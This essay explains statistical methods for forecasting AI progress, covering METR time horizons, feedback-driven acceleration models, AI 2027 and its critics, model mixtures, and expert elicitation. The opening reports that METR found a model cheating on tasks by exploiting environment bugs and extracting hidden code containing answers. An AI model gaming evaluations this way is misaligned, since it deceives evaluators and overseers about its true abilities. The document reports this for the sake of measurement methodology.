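When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait for 167 hours at four months per doubling |
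|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 16 months |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, which makes the two larger figures hard to believe as measures of ability. A bootstrap cannot reveal this problem, because it resamples results that have already been scored.

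#### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the 167-hour milestone is more than five times as long as any of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A test can put an upper bound on a system's ability only if the system fails enough hard tasks. As Lee notes, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval reaches so far upward. Adding long tasks helps tighten this bound. When METR went from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

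Eight attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, because repeated attempts usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, about 60% would have been.

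Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They do over most of the range, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Accounting for this moved some horizon estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

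This matters for extrapolation because going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, nearly the same number as going from 12 hours to 167. The historical trend therefore includes one run of doublings that took little extra ability. The next run could be just as easy, or unusually hard, and no one can tell which from a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the roughly linear relationship to hold for longer tasks.

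### When the process changes

A forecaster could in principle include every error described so far in the simulation. The 80% interval would then contain the outcome 80% of the time, provided that the process that produced the past data continues unchanged. Every run draws a straight line, so the spread of the runs shows only how precisely the data determine that line.

This assumption has probably failed once already. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there would have given 3.1 hours by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a year later. A doubling time of 162 days, the fast end of METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2019 on its old suite, would have given 4.4 hours, but METR measured 12 hours. Scatter, measurement error and the change of task suite explain some of the gap, but an error of two doublings in one year is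 large even after allowing for them.

A forecast of future growth should depend on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and which developers were scaling up quickly from a small base. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. If that explanation is right, the 89-day doubling time reflects a temporary speedup, and projecting it for several years would be a mistake even if METR had measured it perfectly.

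The process could also speed up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, mainly because AI was helping with the research. If the horizon's doubling time halved from 131 days, 3.8 doublings would take about eight months. That is slightly earlier than the simulation's 10% quantile, so an outcome with about a 10% chance in the forecast would become the typical one. Growth might even be faster than exponential, but METR says there is little data on how much faster.

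Progress on METR's tasks may also differ from progress at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks and finds that the 80% horizon on them grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover only four months, and one company's tasks are a different sample from METR's. But a forecaster who needs a date for automated research, rather than for a score on METR's suite, has to add the uncertainty about how the two are related, which no interval on METR's chart includes.

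## Modelling feedback and combining models

If AI systems help with AI research, better systems speed up the work that produces still better ones. The straight-line projections in the previous section leave out this feedback loop. A model that includes it can fit past data about as well and still assign far more probability to very fast progress.

### How feedback shortens the wait

Let A be a measure of capability, such as the time horizon. A simple feedback model is

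dA/dt = k × A^(1+φ),

where k sets the pace and φ (phi) sets how the growth rate changes as A rises. If φ is zero, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With a negative φ, each doubling takes longer than the last. With a positive φ, each takes less time.

Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives, for any φ other than zero,

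A(t) = A₀ × (1 − φkA₀^φ × t)^(−1/φ).

When φ is positive, the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite at time 1/(φkA₀^φ). Exponential growth also passes every level eventually, but it stays finite at every date. Physical quantities such as computing power can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing them before that time. Capability may still pass every milestone the forecaster cares about before the equation fails.

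Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before, so a φ of 0.152 makes each doubling 10% shorter. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one's time, n doublings take T × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r) months. With a first doubling of four months and r = 0.9, the total is 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, which never exceeds 40 however many doublings there are.

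| Each doubling, compared with the last | 3.8 doublings | 12 doublings | 20 doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 17 months | 86 months | 229 months | Never |
| Same length | 15 months | 48 months | 80 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 14 months | 37 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 13 months | 29 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 15% shorter | 12 months | 23 months | 26 months | 27 months |

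Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, 3.8 doublings lead to a month of human work, 12 to about 25 working years, and 20 to more than 6,000 working years. The choice of row hardly matters for the month-long milestone, but it changes the wait for the distant one from about two years to 19.

These rows are barely distinguishable in the data. After 13 months, the curve with 10% shorter doublings has completed 3.8 doublings and the steady trend 3.3. This gap of half a doubling is smaller than the typical scatter of a single system around METR's trend, which was 0.66 doublings in the six-system fit. A steady trend with a doubling time of 3.5 months would match the feedback curve exactly at 13 months, and METR's data allow for a doubling time that short. Yet that steady trend needs 69 months for 20 doublings, almost three years more than the feedback curve.

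### The *AI 2027* model and its critic

The 10% figure comes from a real forecast. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The group thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, though most of them had a later median. They released the scenario with a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

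One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a required length. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, recalled the weights for different growth curves in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He gave about 45% to exponential growth, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth slower than exponential.

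In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, mainly of the shape of that curve. The model's first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reached infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. Starting at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would not change that limit. The model used exactly 10% in every run. At 5% the limit would have been 90 months, and at 15% it would have been 30, so leaving out this uncertainty made the forecast look much more certain than it was.

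titotal also showed that many other curves fit METR's data and lead to very different dates, and that the model did badly when run backwards over past years. Rather than offer a rival date, titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of the criticism. A bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI research had made the median nine months too early and caused much of the poor fit to the past. After the fix, the accelerating curve matched past horizons better, but the exponential one matched them worse. The group admits that the better match was luck, because it had not tested the model on the past before publication. Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter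 Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors concluded, however, that they should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%, although they called their original argument for it underdeveloped. By the 2026 interview, Lifland had raised that probability to about 90%, with a wide range for how quickly the doubling times shrink.

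His main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that point after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He adds that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, because the ability to plan and correct mistakes helps with all long tasks.

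The argument depends on what a time horizon measures. The AI Futures Project defines task length by how long humans take, and an AI can in principle beat humans at every length. People who think of length as intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, see no reason for the horizon ever to become infinite. Even on the group's definition, the argument shows only that growth must accelerate eventually. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and have the horizon become infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition until people agree on a trend to extrapolate. He added that if systems are getting better at long tasks in particular, METR's fitted success curves should flatten, but that this did not seem to be happening yet.

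titotal was right that nothing justified a fixed 10%. But a model with no acceleration also assumes a particular φ, namely zero, and the past data do not justify that choice any better.

### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a new model in December 2025. Like most such models, it needs an anchor, an estimate of how much AI must improve to reach a milestone. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, which she too defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. She then projected when that much would be attainable, with a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

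In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports that the three probabilities fall to about 3%, 20% and 61% when superforecasters' 2022 predictions replace some of Cotra's inputs, but not her estimate of the computing power required. Cotra thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, because data, testing or regulation could delay it even once the computing power was affordable.

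#### Milestones and the research loop

The AI Futures Model takes its anchors from present AI systems. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path into automating coding, automating research taste, and an intelligence explosion. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's human software engineers. The later ones are:

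- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading system multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. In the model, research staff and computing power grow more slowly in later years because companies cannot keep increasing either at the present rate, so progress would slow without feedback.

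On AXRP, Lifland explains the feedback in a simplified form that holds computing power fixed. Let S be software efficiency, the multiplier that better algorithms provide, and let R be the accumulated stock of research. Raising S tenfold requires multiplying R by 10^β, so R is proportional to S^β. A large β means steep diminishing returns. Each tenfold rise in S also improves AI's research taste, which multiplies the rate at which research accumulates by 10^M, so dR/dt is proportional to S^M. Combining the two relationships gives

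dS/dt ∝ S^(1 + M − β).

This is the equation from the start of the section with φ = M − β. Growth accelerates if M is greater than β, which is Lifland's condition for a software-driven intelligence explosion. If β is 1.0, each doubling is 13% shorter than the last when M is 1.2 and 7% longer when M is 0.9, so a modest error in either M or β can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

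The modellers estimate both numbers indirectly. They infer β from the history of AI progress. For M, they combine surveys on how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's with an estimate of how fast AI will move through that range. They base this estimate partly on other fields where AI has already moved through the human range.

The *AI 2027* model handled diminishing returns incorrectly. It assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would also improve twice as fast. Lifland illustrates the mistake with an AI that speeds up research a million times when algorithms are already close to their physical limits. Progress would still be slow, because hardly any improvements would be left to find. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because it corrected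 this mistake.

#### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

The model originally used the time horizon alone to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two serious weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend will accelerate. The required horizon is a judgement that can change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his median requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1.2 hours,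 the change brings the date forward by only two months. A forecast that relies more on acceleration therefore depends less on the required horizon and more on the shape of the curve.

In August 2026 the group added two anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the gain, uplift minus 1, as an exponential. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

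| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's medians, and each other row changes one input to a value he considered. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The shorter doubling time comes from the Anthropic surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model. An uplift of 32 is the full model's median for an Automated Coder. The largest difference, 20 months, comes from disagreement about how much AI helps now, which people can in principle measure.

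The revenue anchor models the leading AI company's annualised revenue as an exponential function of Epoch's capabilities index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points, which is about a year's progress. The group expects this growth to slow, and uses five- to sevenfold growth a year as its median for the current rate. Revenue is easy to observe but only indirectly related to coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies devote to customers, neither of which the fitted curve includes.

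Each author runs the model separately with each anchor and takes a weighted mixture of the results. They give uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder implies, and because they expect the gain in uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than the time horizon. The time horizon, however, is easier to measure.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weak support because the three versions share the rest of the model and one person chose the inputs for all of them. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift estimates.

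After running the model, the authors adjusted the output for things it leaves out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these final forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
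| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and largely the same evidence. Their 10% quantiles are within five months of one another, but their 90% quantiles are 40 years apart. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, so he reduced them to 60% and 80%. He also adjusted the wait between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by hand, giving a 25% chance that it must last at least six months, to allow for delays the model might have missed. Choices like these set the probability of the fastest outcomes, and there are no past cases to check them against.

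### What a mixture does to the tail

A forecaster can mix any number of models the way Ann blended two, by giving each a weight and taking the weighted average of their probabilities. In a simulation, this means choosing a model at random at the start of each run, using the weights as the probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a steady-trend model, in which a milestone has a 0.1% chance of arriving within two years, and 10% to a feedback model, in which the chance is 30%. The combined tail probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. The feedback model contributes 3 percentage points, about 97% of the total, even though the forecaster considers that model unlikely.

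| Weight on the feedback model | Chance within two years | Share from the feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 86% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 99% |
| 50% | 15.1% | 99.7% |

The mixture's tail probability is almost proportional to the feedback model's weight. Refining the steady-trend model's doubling time and scatter hardly changes that probability. If the steady-trend model's 0.1% should have been 1%, the mixture would rise only from 3.1% to 3.9%. The feedback model's 30% estimate needs as much attention as its weight, since halving either one has nearly the same effect.

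A forecaster combining models has to average their probabilities at each date, rather than the dates at which they reach a given probability. For example, one blend gives 90% weight to Ann's forecast and 10% to a faster model. Ann's 1% quantile is 1.9 years and the faster model's is 0.3 years, so the weighted average of the dates is 1.7 years. But in the mixture, the chance of arrival reaches 1% after only ten months, because the faster model already gives a 10% chance by then and has 10% of the weight.

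The dispute over *AI 2027* was largely about one such weight, the probability given to the accelerating curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that defends using imperfect forecasts, nevertheless describes setting it to about zero because the curve looked suspect. Lifland first gave accelerating growth 45% and later about 90%. If the first doubling takes four months, 20 doublings take 35 months when each is 10% shorter than the last and 80 months when all are the same length. If these were the only two possibilities, the chance of 20 doublings within three years would equal the weight on the accelerating curve, so it would range from about zero to about 90% across these estimates.

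### Defending the weights

Model weights are usually learned from data with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two models by how much better one of them predicted what happened. With the trend data, this changes the weights little. Suppose the steady trend starts with a weight of 90% and the accelerating curve, with 10% shorter doublings, starts with 10%, and a new system appears after 13 months. The two predictions are then half a doubling apart, and the scatter is 0.66 doublings. A result exactly on the accelerating curve would therefore favour it by a factor of only 1.33, raising its weight from 10% to 13%. A result exactly on the steady trend would lower that weight to 8%. More systems would help, but they share measurement errors, and a steady trend with a slightly shorter doubling time can match most of what the accelerating curve predicts.

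Evidence about the feedback itself can move the weight on the feedback model further. A model without feedback predicts that AI does not speed up AI research, while a feedback model predicts a growing speed-up that observers can look for now. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a finding had a 20% chance if the feedback model is right and 2% if the steady trend is right, allowing for mistakes by METR. The finding then favours the feedback model by a factor of ten, which raises a 10% weight on that model to 53% and the 3.1% chance in the earlier example to 15.8%.

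The 20% and 2% are judgements, and METR's evidence is compatible with other values. METR said that it would not be surprised by any overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In the November update, every author concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put that chance somewhat below 50%, noting that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can shift dates greatly.

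The same finding shows that a mixture can be too narrow even when it includes feedback. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the simulation runs that did not match the new estimate. The remaining runs came from the edge of the old distribution, where their number and behaviour depended heavily on the assumed spread of each input. They also looked for structural errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

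In August, Lifland and Halstead both treated unknown errors in the model as a reason for later dates. Lifland had some evidence for this, because his own estimate of 2030 for a superhuman coder by then looked better than the old model's December 2028. The METR finding then revealed an error in the other direction. One large error in each direction is a better reason to add probability to both tails than to move the whole forecast later.

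The number of models of each kind is a poor guide to how much weight that kind should get. If a forecaster averages nine steady-trend models and one feedback model equally, feedback gets 10% of the weight only because people have published more steady-trend models. Nine models that share the same assumption should together get little more weight than one of them would alone. It makes more sense to divide the weight first between mechanisms, such as steady growth, acceleration and slowdown, and then among the models within each.

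A forecaster who can't settle on a weight can start with a final probability and calculate the weight it implies. In the two-model example, the chance of arrival within two years stays below 1% only if the feedback model's weight is below 3%. Someone who reports less than 1% therefore needs a reason to be at least 97% sure that the feedback model is wrong, or to think that its 30% estimate is much too high.

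## Asking forecasters for tail probabilities and pooling the answers

A forecaster has to judge how much weight to put on a feedback model and how likely very fast progress is under that model. She can try to improve on her own judgement by asking several people and combining their answers. But the wording of the question, the curve she fits to the answers and the rule she uses to combine them can each change a tail probability roughly tenfold.

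### Fixed probabilities or fixed values

As in AI Impacts' surveys, a questioner can fix the probabilities and ask for values, or fix the values and ask for probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats with 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. In the quantile format, participants gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more".

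Asking for quantiles was a much better way to identify good forecasters than asking for probabilities. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. This higher reliability doesn't show that people's 5% quantiles are right. Some participants gave quantiles that went down when they should have gone up, so surveys that use this format should explain it clearly and check that the quantiles are in order.

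Another drawback of fixed ranges is that they reveal what the questioner expects. Someone who sees "95 or more" as the top range will infer that 95 is high. But a planner with a two-year deadline needs the chance of arrival within two years, and asking for it directly avoids interpolation. It is worth asking both ways and having respondents reconcile their answers.

People who start from a best guess and work outwards tend to give narrower ranges than people who start from the extremes and work inwards, so surveys should ask for the outer quantiles before the median. Respondents can also draw the whole distribution. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild knew the correct answers because they controlled the information each person saw. Quantiles computed from distributions that people built on a graphical interface were more accurate than quantiles that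 people stated directly.

### Three answers and a curve

Few surveys ask for quantiles as extreme as 1%, so the tail depends on which curve is fitted to the answers, as it did with Ann's quartiles. Suppose a respondent forecasts the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart on a given future date, and gives 3, 7 and 14 hours as her 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours matches all three answers to the nearest hour. So does a lognormal with a median of 6.75 hours and a spread of 1.09.

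| Chance that the horizon exceeds | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 25% | 25% |
| 30 hours | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 hours | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.65% |

Nothing the respondent has said favours either column. At 100 hours the two differ by a factor of more than 140, entirely because of the analyst's choice of distribution family. If the analyst also asked for her 95% quantile, an answer near 30 hours would favour the exponential and one near 40 the lognormal. Estimates beyond that quantile would still depend on the chosen family.

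*The Probability Conflation* (2023) makes a broader complaint, that forecasting tournaments and expert judgement fail to capture tail risk. Tournaments usually ask for the probability of passing a threshold K, but the harm may depend on how far past K the outcome goes. If P(X > K) = p, the tail contributes

K × p + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards,

to the expected value of X. Take a power-law tail, where P(X > x) = p × (K/x)^α. The contribution is then K × p × α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 × K × p when α is 3 and 11 × K × p when α is 1.1. Two forecasters could agree exactly on p and still be a factor of seven apart on the expected size of the tail.

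Defenders of tournaments answer that anyone who recommends costly precautions relies on a tacit probability of the rare event, so it may as well be explicit. They admit that nobody knows how much training improves such judgements. The objection is a reason for questionnaires to ask about several thresholds, because readers can learn something about the shape of the tail from the chances of passing 50, 100 and 200 hours together that they can't learn from one of them alone.

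### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is the largest regular source of such forecasts for AI. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and for uncertain quantities the institute usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

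Experts who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with everyone invited and found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism (a movement with a strong interest in AI risk), compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of invitees. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as access to unreleased systems.

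In one question, experts forecast the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and their median answer was 18%. The several ways to describe the range around that number measure different things.

| Range | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% | 30% |
| Median expert's 25% and 75% quantiles | 9% | 28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% |

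The top row measures only disagreement, the middle row measures only a typical expert's own uncertainty, and the pooled distribution includes both. Murphy and colleagues construct the pooled distribution by fitting a curve to each expert's three quantiles and averaging the curves. They use a beta distribution for quantities with limits at both ends and a gamma distribution for those with one limit. An exponential is a gamma distribution, so for the respondent who gave 3, 7 and 14 hours, this method would produce a thin tail close to the exponential's, however likely she thought 100 hours was. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

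The variance of the pooled distribution splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

For working hours in 2030, the pooled standard deviation is 22 percentage points. Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 47%, which correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. Across all the LEAP questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, the shares are 49% for experts' own uncertainty and 51% for disagreement. A report that gives only a typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the variance. These shares are less certain than they look, because variance depends heavily on the tails, which come from the fitted curves.

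Disagreement between experts also makes up a larger share of the variance at longer horizons. For 2025, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points, and about 65% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty. For 2030, the disagreement between experts is more than four times as large, while their own uncertainty is about three and a half times as large.

The background information in a question can also affect forecasts. The institute told respondents that the current share of working hours was 2%. A later version of the same source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A respondent who forecast a multiple of the current level would have started from about half the later midpoint.

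### Intervals that are too narrow

People asked for ranges often give ones that are too narrow, probably in part because they work outwards from a best guess. The price of computing power soon moved outside the 90% interval that superforecasters gave in the institute's 2022 tournament.

Forecasters can do much better when giving probabilities for simple events. In a three-year geopolitical tournament with thousands of participants, they were overconfident by only about three percentage points overall. Their overconfidence was greatest in their most confident forecasts, though, and a three-point error is large relative to a small probability. A forecaster who says 2% when 5% is right has understated the risk by more than half.

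LEAP's forecasts allow a rough check for overconfidence before the outcomes are known. The median expert's 50% range for working hours runs from 9% to 28%, and about half of the other experts' medians lie outside it. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because those medians are only forecasts. But an expert who respects her colleagues should probably widen a range that excludes so many of their best guesses, unless she can say what they have missed.

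### Small probabilities

Forecasts below about 1% have a more basic problem than width. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two opposite errors. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but when asked to think about it, they give it far too high a probability. Asking may therefore change the answer, and describing a vivid scenario of very fast progress so that respondents don't ignore it could push them into the second error.

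In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks. In a related survey of the public, answers given as percentages differed so much from answers given as odds ("1 in 10,000") that the institute's own staff were surprised. One employee thought the tournament's participants were less affected, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had measured the effect in those groups.

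Whether forecasters are asked about an event directly or about its causes can make as much difference. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined there as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Cotra's biological anchors model gave about 35% when analysts used superforecasters' estimates for some of its inputs. The superforecasters weren't contradicting themselves, because they had not endorsed Cotra's model and the two figures use somewhat different definitions of the event.

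The institute planned to identify and test better ways of eliciting low probabilities, and later had a project under way. Ezra Karger, who works there, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's figures might be too high or too low but were still useful to compare with one another. This seems right for the fast tail as well. If a respondent says 0.1% for one milestone and 0.5% for another, the fivefold ratio may deserve more trust than either number. Restating each answer in the other format ("that is 1 in 1,000, do you still agree?") takes little effort and will catch some of the worst mistakes.

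### Paying forecasters before the outcome

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which works only if the outcome is known soon enough to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this design suits existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Forecasts of AI decades ahead have the same problem.

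Reciprocal scoring allows forecasters to be scored without waiting for the outcome. Two groups answer the same question without communicating, and each person earns more the closer she comes to predicting the other group's median. If she believes the other group is capable and trying to get the answer right, her best strategy is to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. Reciprocal scoring is an intersubjective measure, meaning that it compares forecasters with their peers. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that such measures also avoid the luck involved in a single outcome. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, and Murphy and colleagues list it as an option for future LEAP questions.

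Scoring forecasters on how closely they predict another group's median cannot establish that the group is right. If everyone in both groups shares the same blind spot, they will all score well. The method also gives a forecaster with private information a reason to hide it, although a tail forecast needs that information. An engineer who has seen unreleased results might believe that a milestone has a 20% chance of happening within two years, but expect the other group's median to be 1%. If her penalty is the squared difference from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.036 for answering 20% and none for answering 1%.

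The tournament's results are hard to interpret for this reason. Forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk. They may have been the best forecasters, or just good at guessing what other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters, and the experts remained more pessimistic. The experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. Reciprocal scoring would reward an answer of 6% from someone predicting the experts and 1% from someone predicting the superforecasters.

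### Averaging probabilities

A linear pool combines forecasts by taking a weighted average of the probabilities. If one forecaster gives a milestone a 1% chance within two years and another gives it 20%, a linear pool with equal weights gives 10.5%. The main alternative is to average the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Here the log odds are −4.60 and −1.39, and their average of −2.99 converts back to a probability of 4.8%.

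The two rules diverge as the lower answer falls. Here the second forecaster stays at 20%.

| Lower forecast | Linear pool | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 10.005% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% |

When two forecasts are averaged linearly, the lower one can never bring the result below half of the higher one. When their log odds are averaged instead, either forecaster can move the result as far as they like, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. This is a serious weakness because estimates of small probabilities are so unstable. In six experiments on how people judge unlikely outcomes, the participants who gave extremely low answers were miscalculating from the probabilities they had been shown, and averaging log odds would have given those answers the most influence.

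The linear pool has the opposite weakness, because one high answer can dominate it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of 2030 at one in a million, but one superforecaster gave 21.9% in the first round. Averaged over 80 people, that answer adds 0.27 percentage points to the mean, which is 2,700 times the median. A median resists both very low and very high answers, but it also ignores a well-informed minority, however large its members think the tail is.

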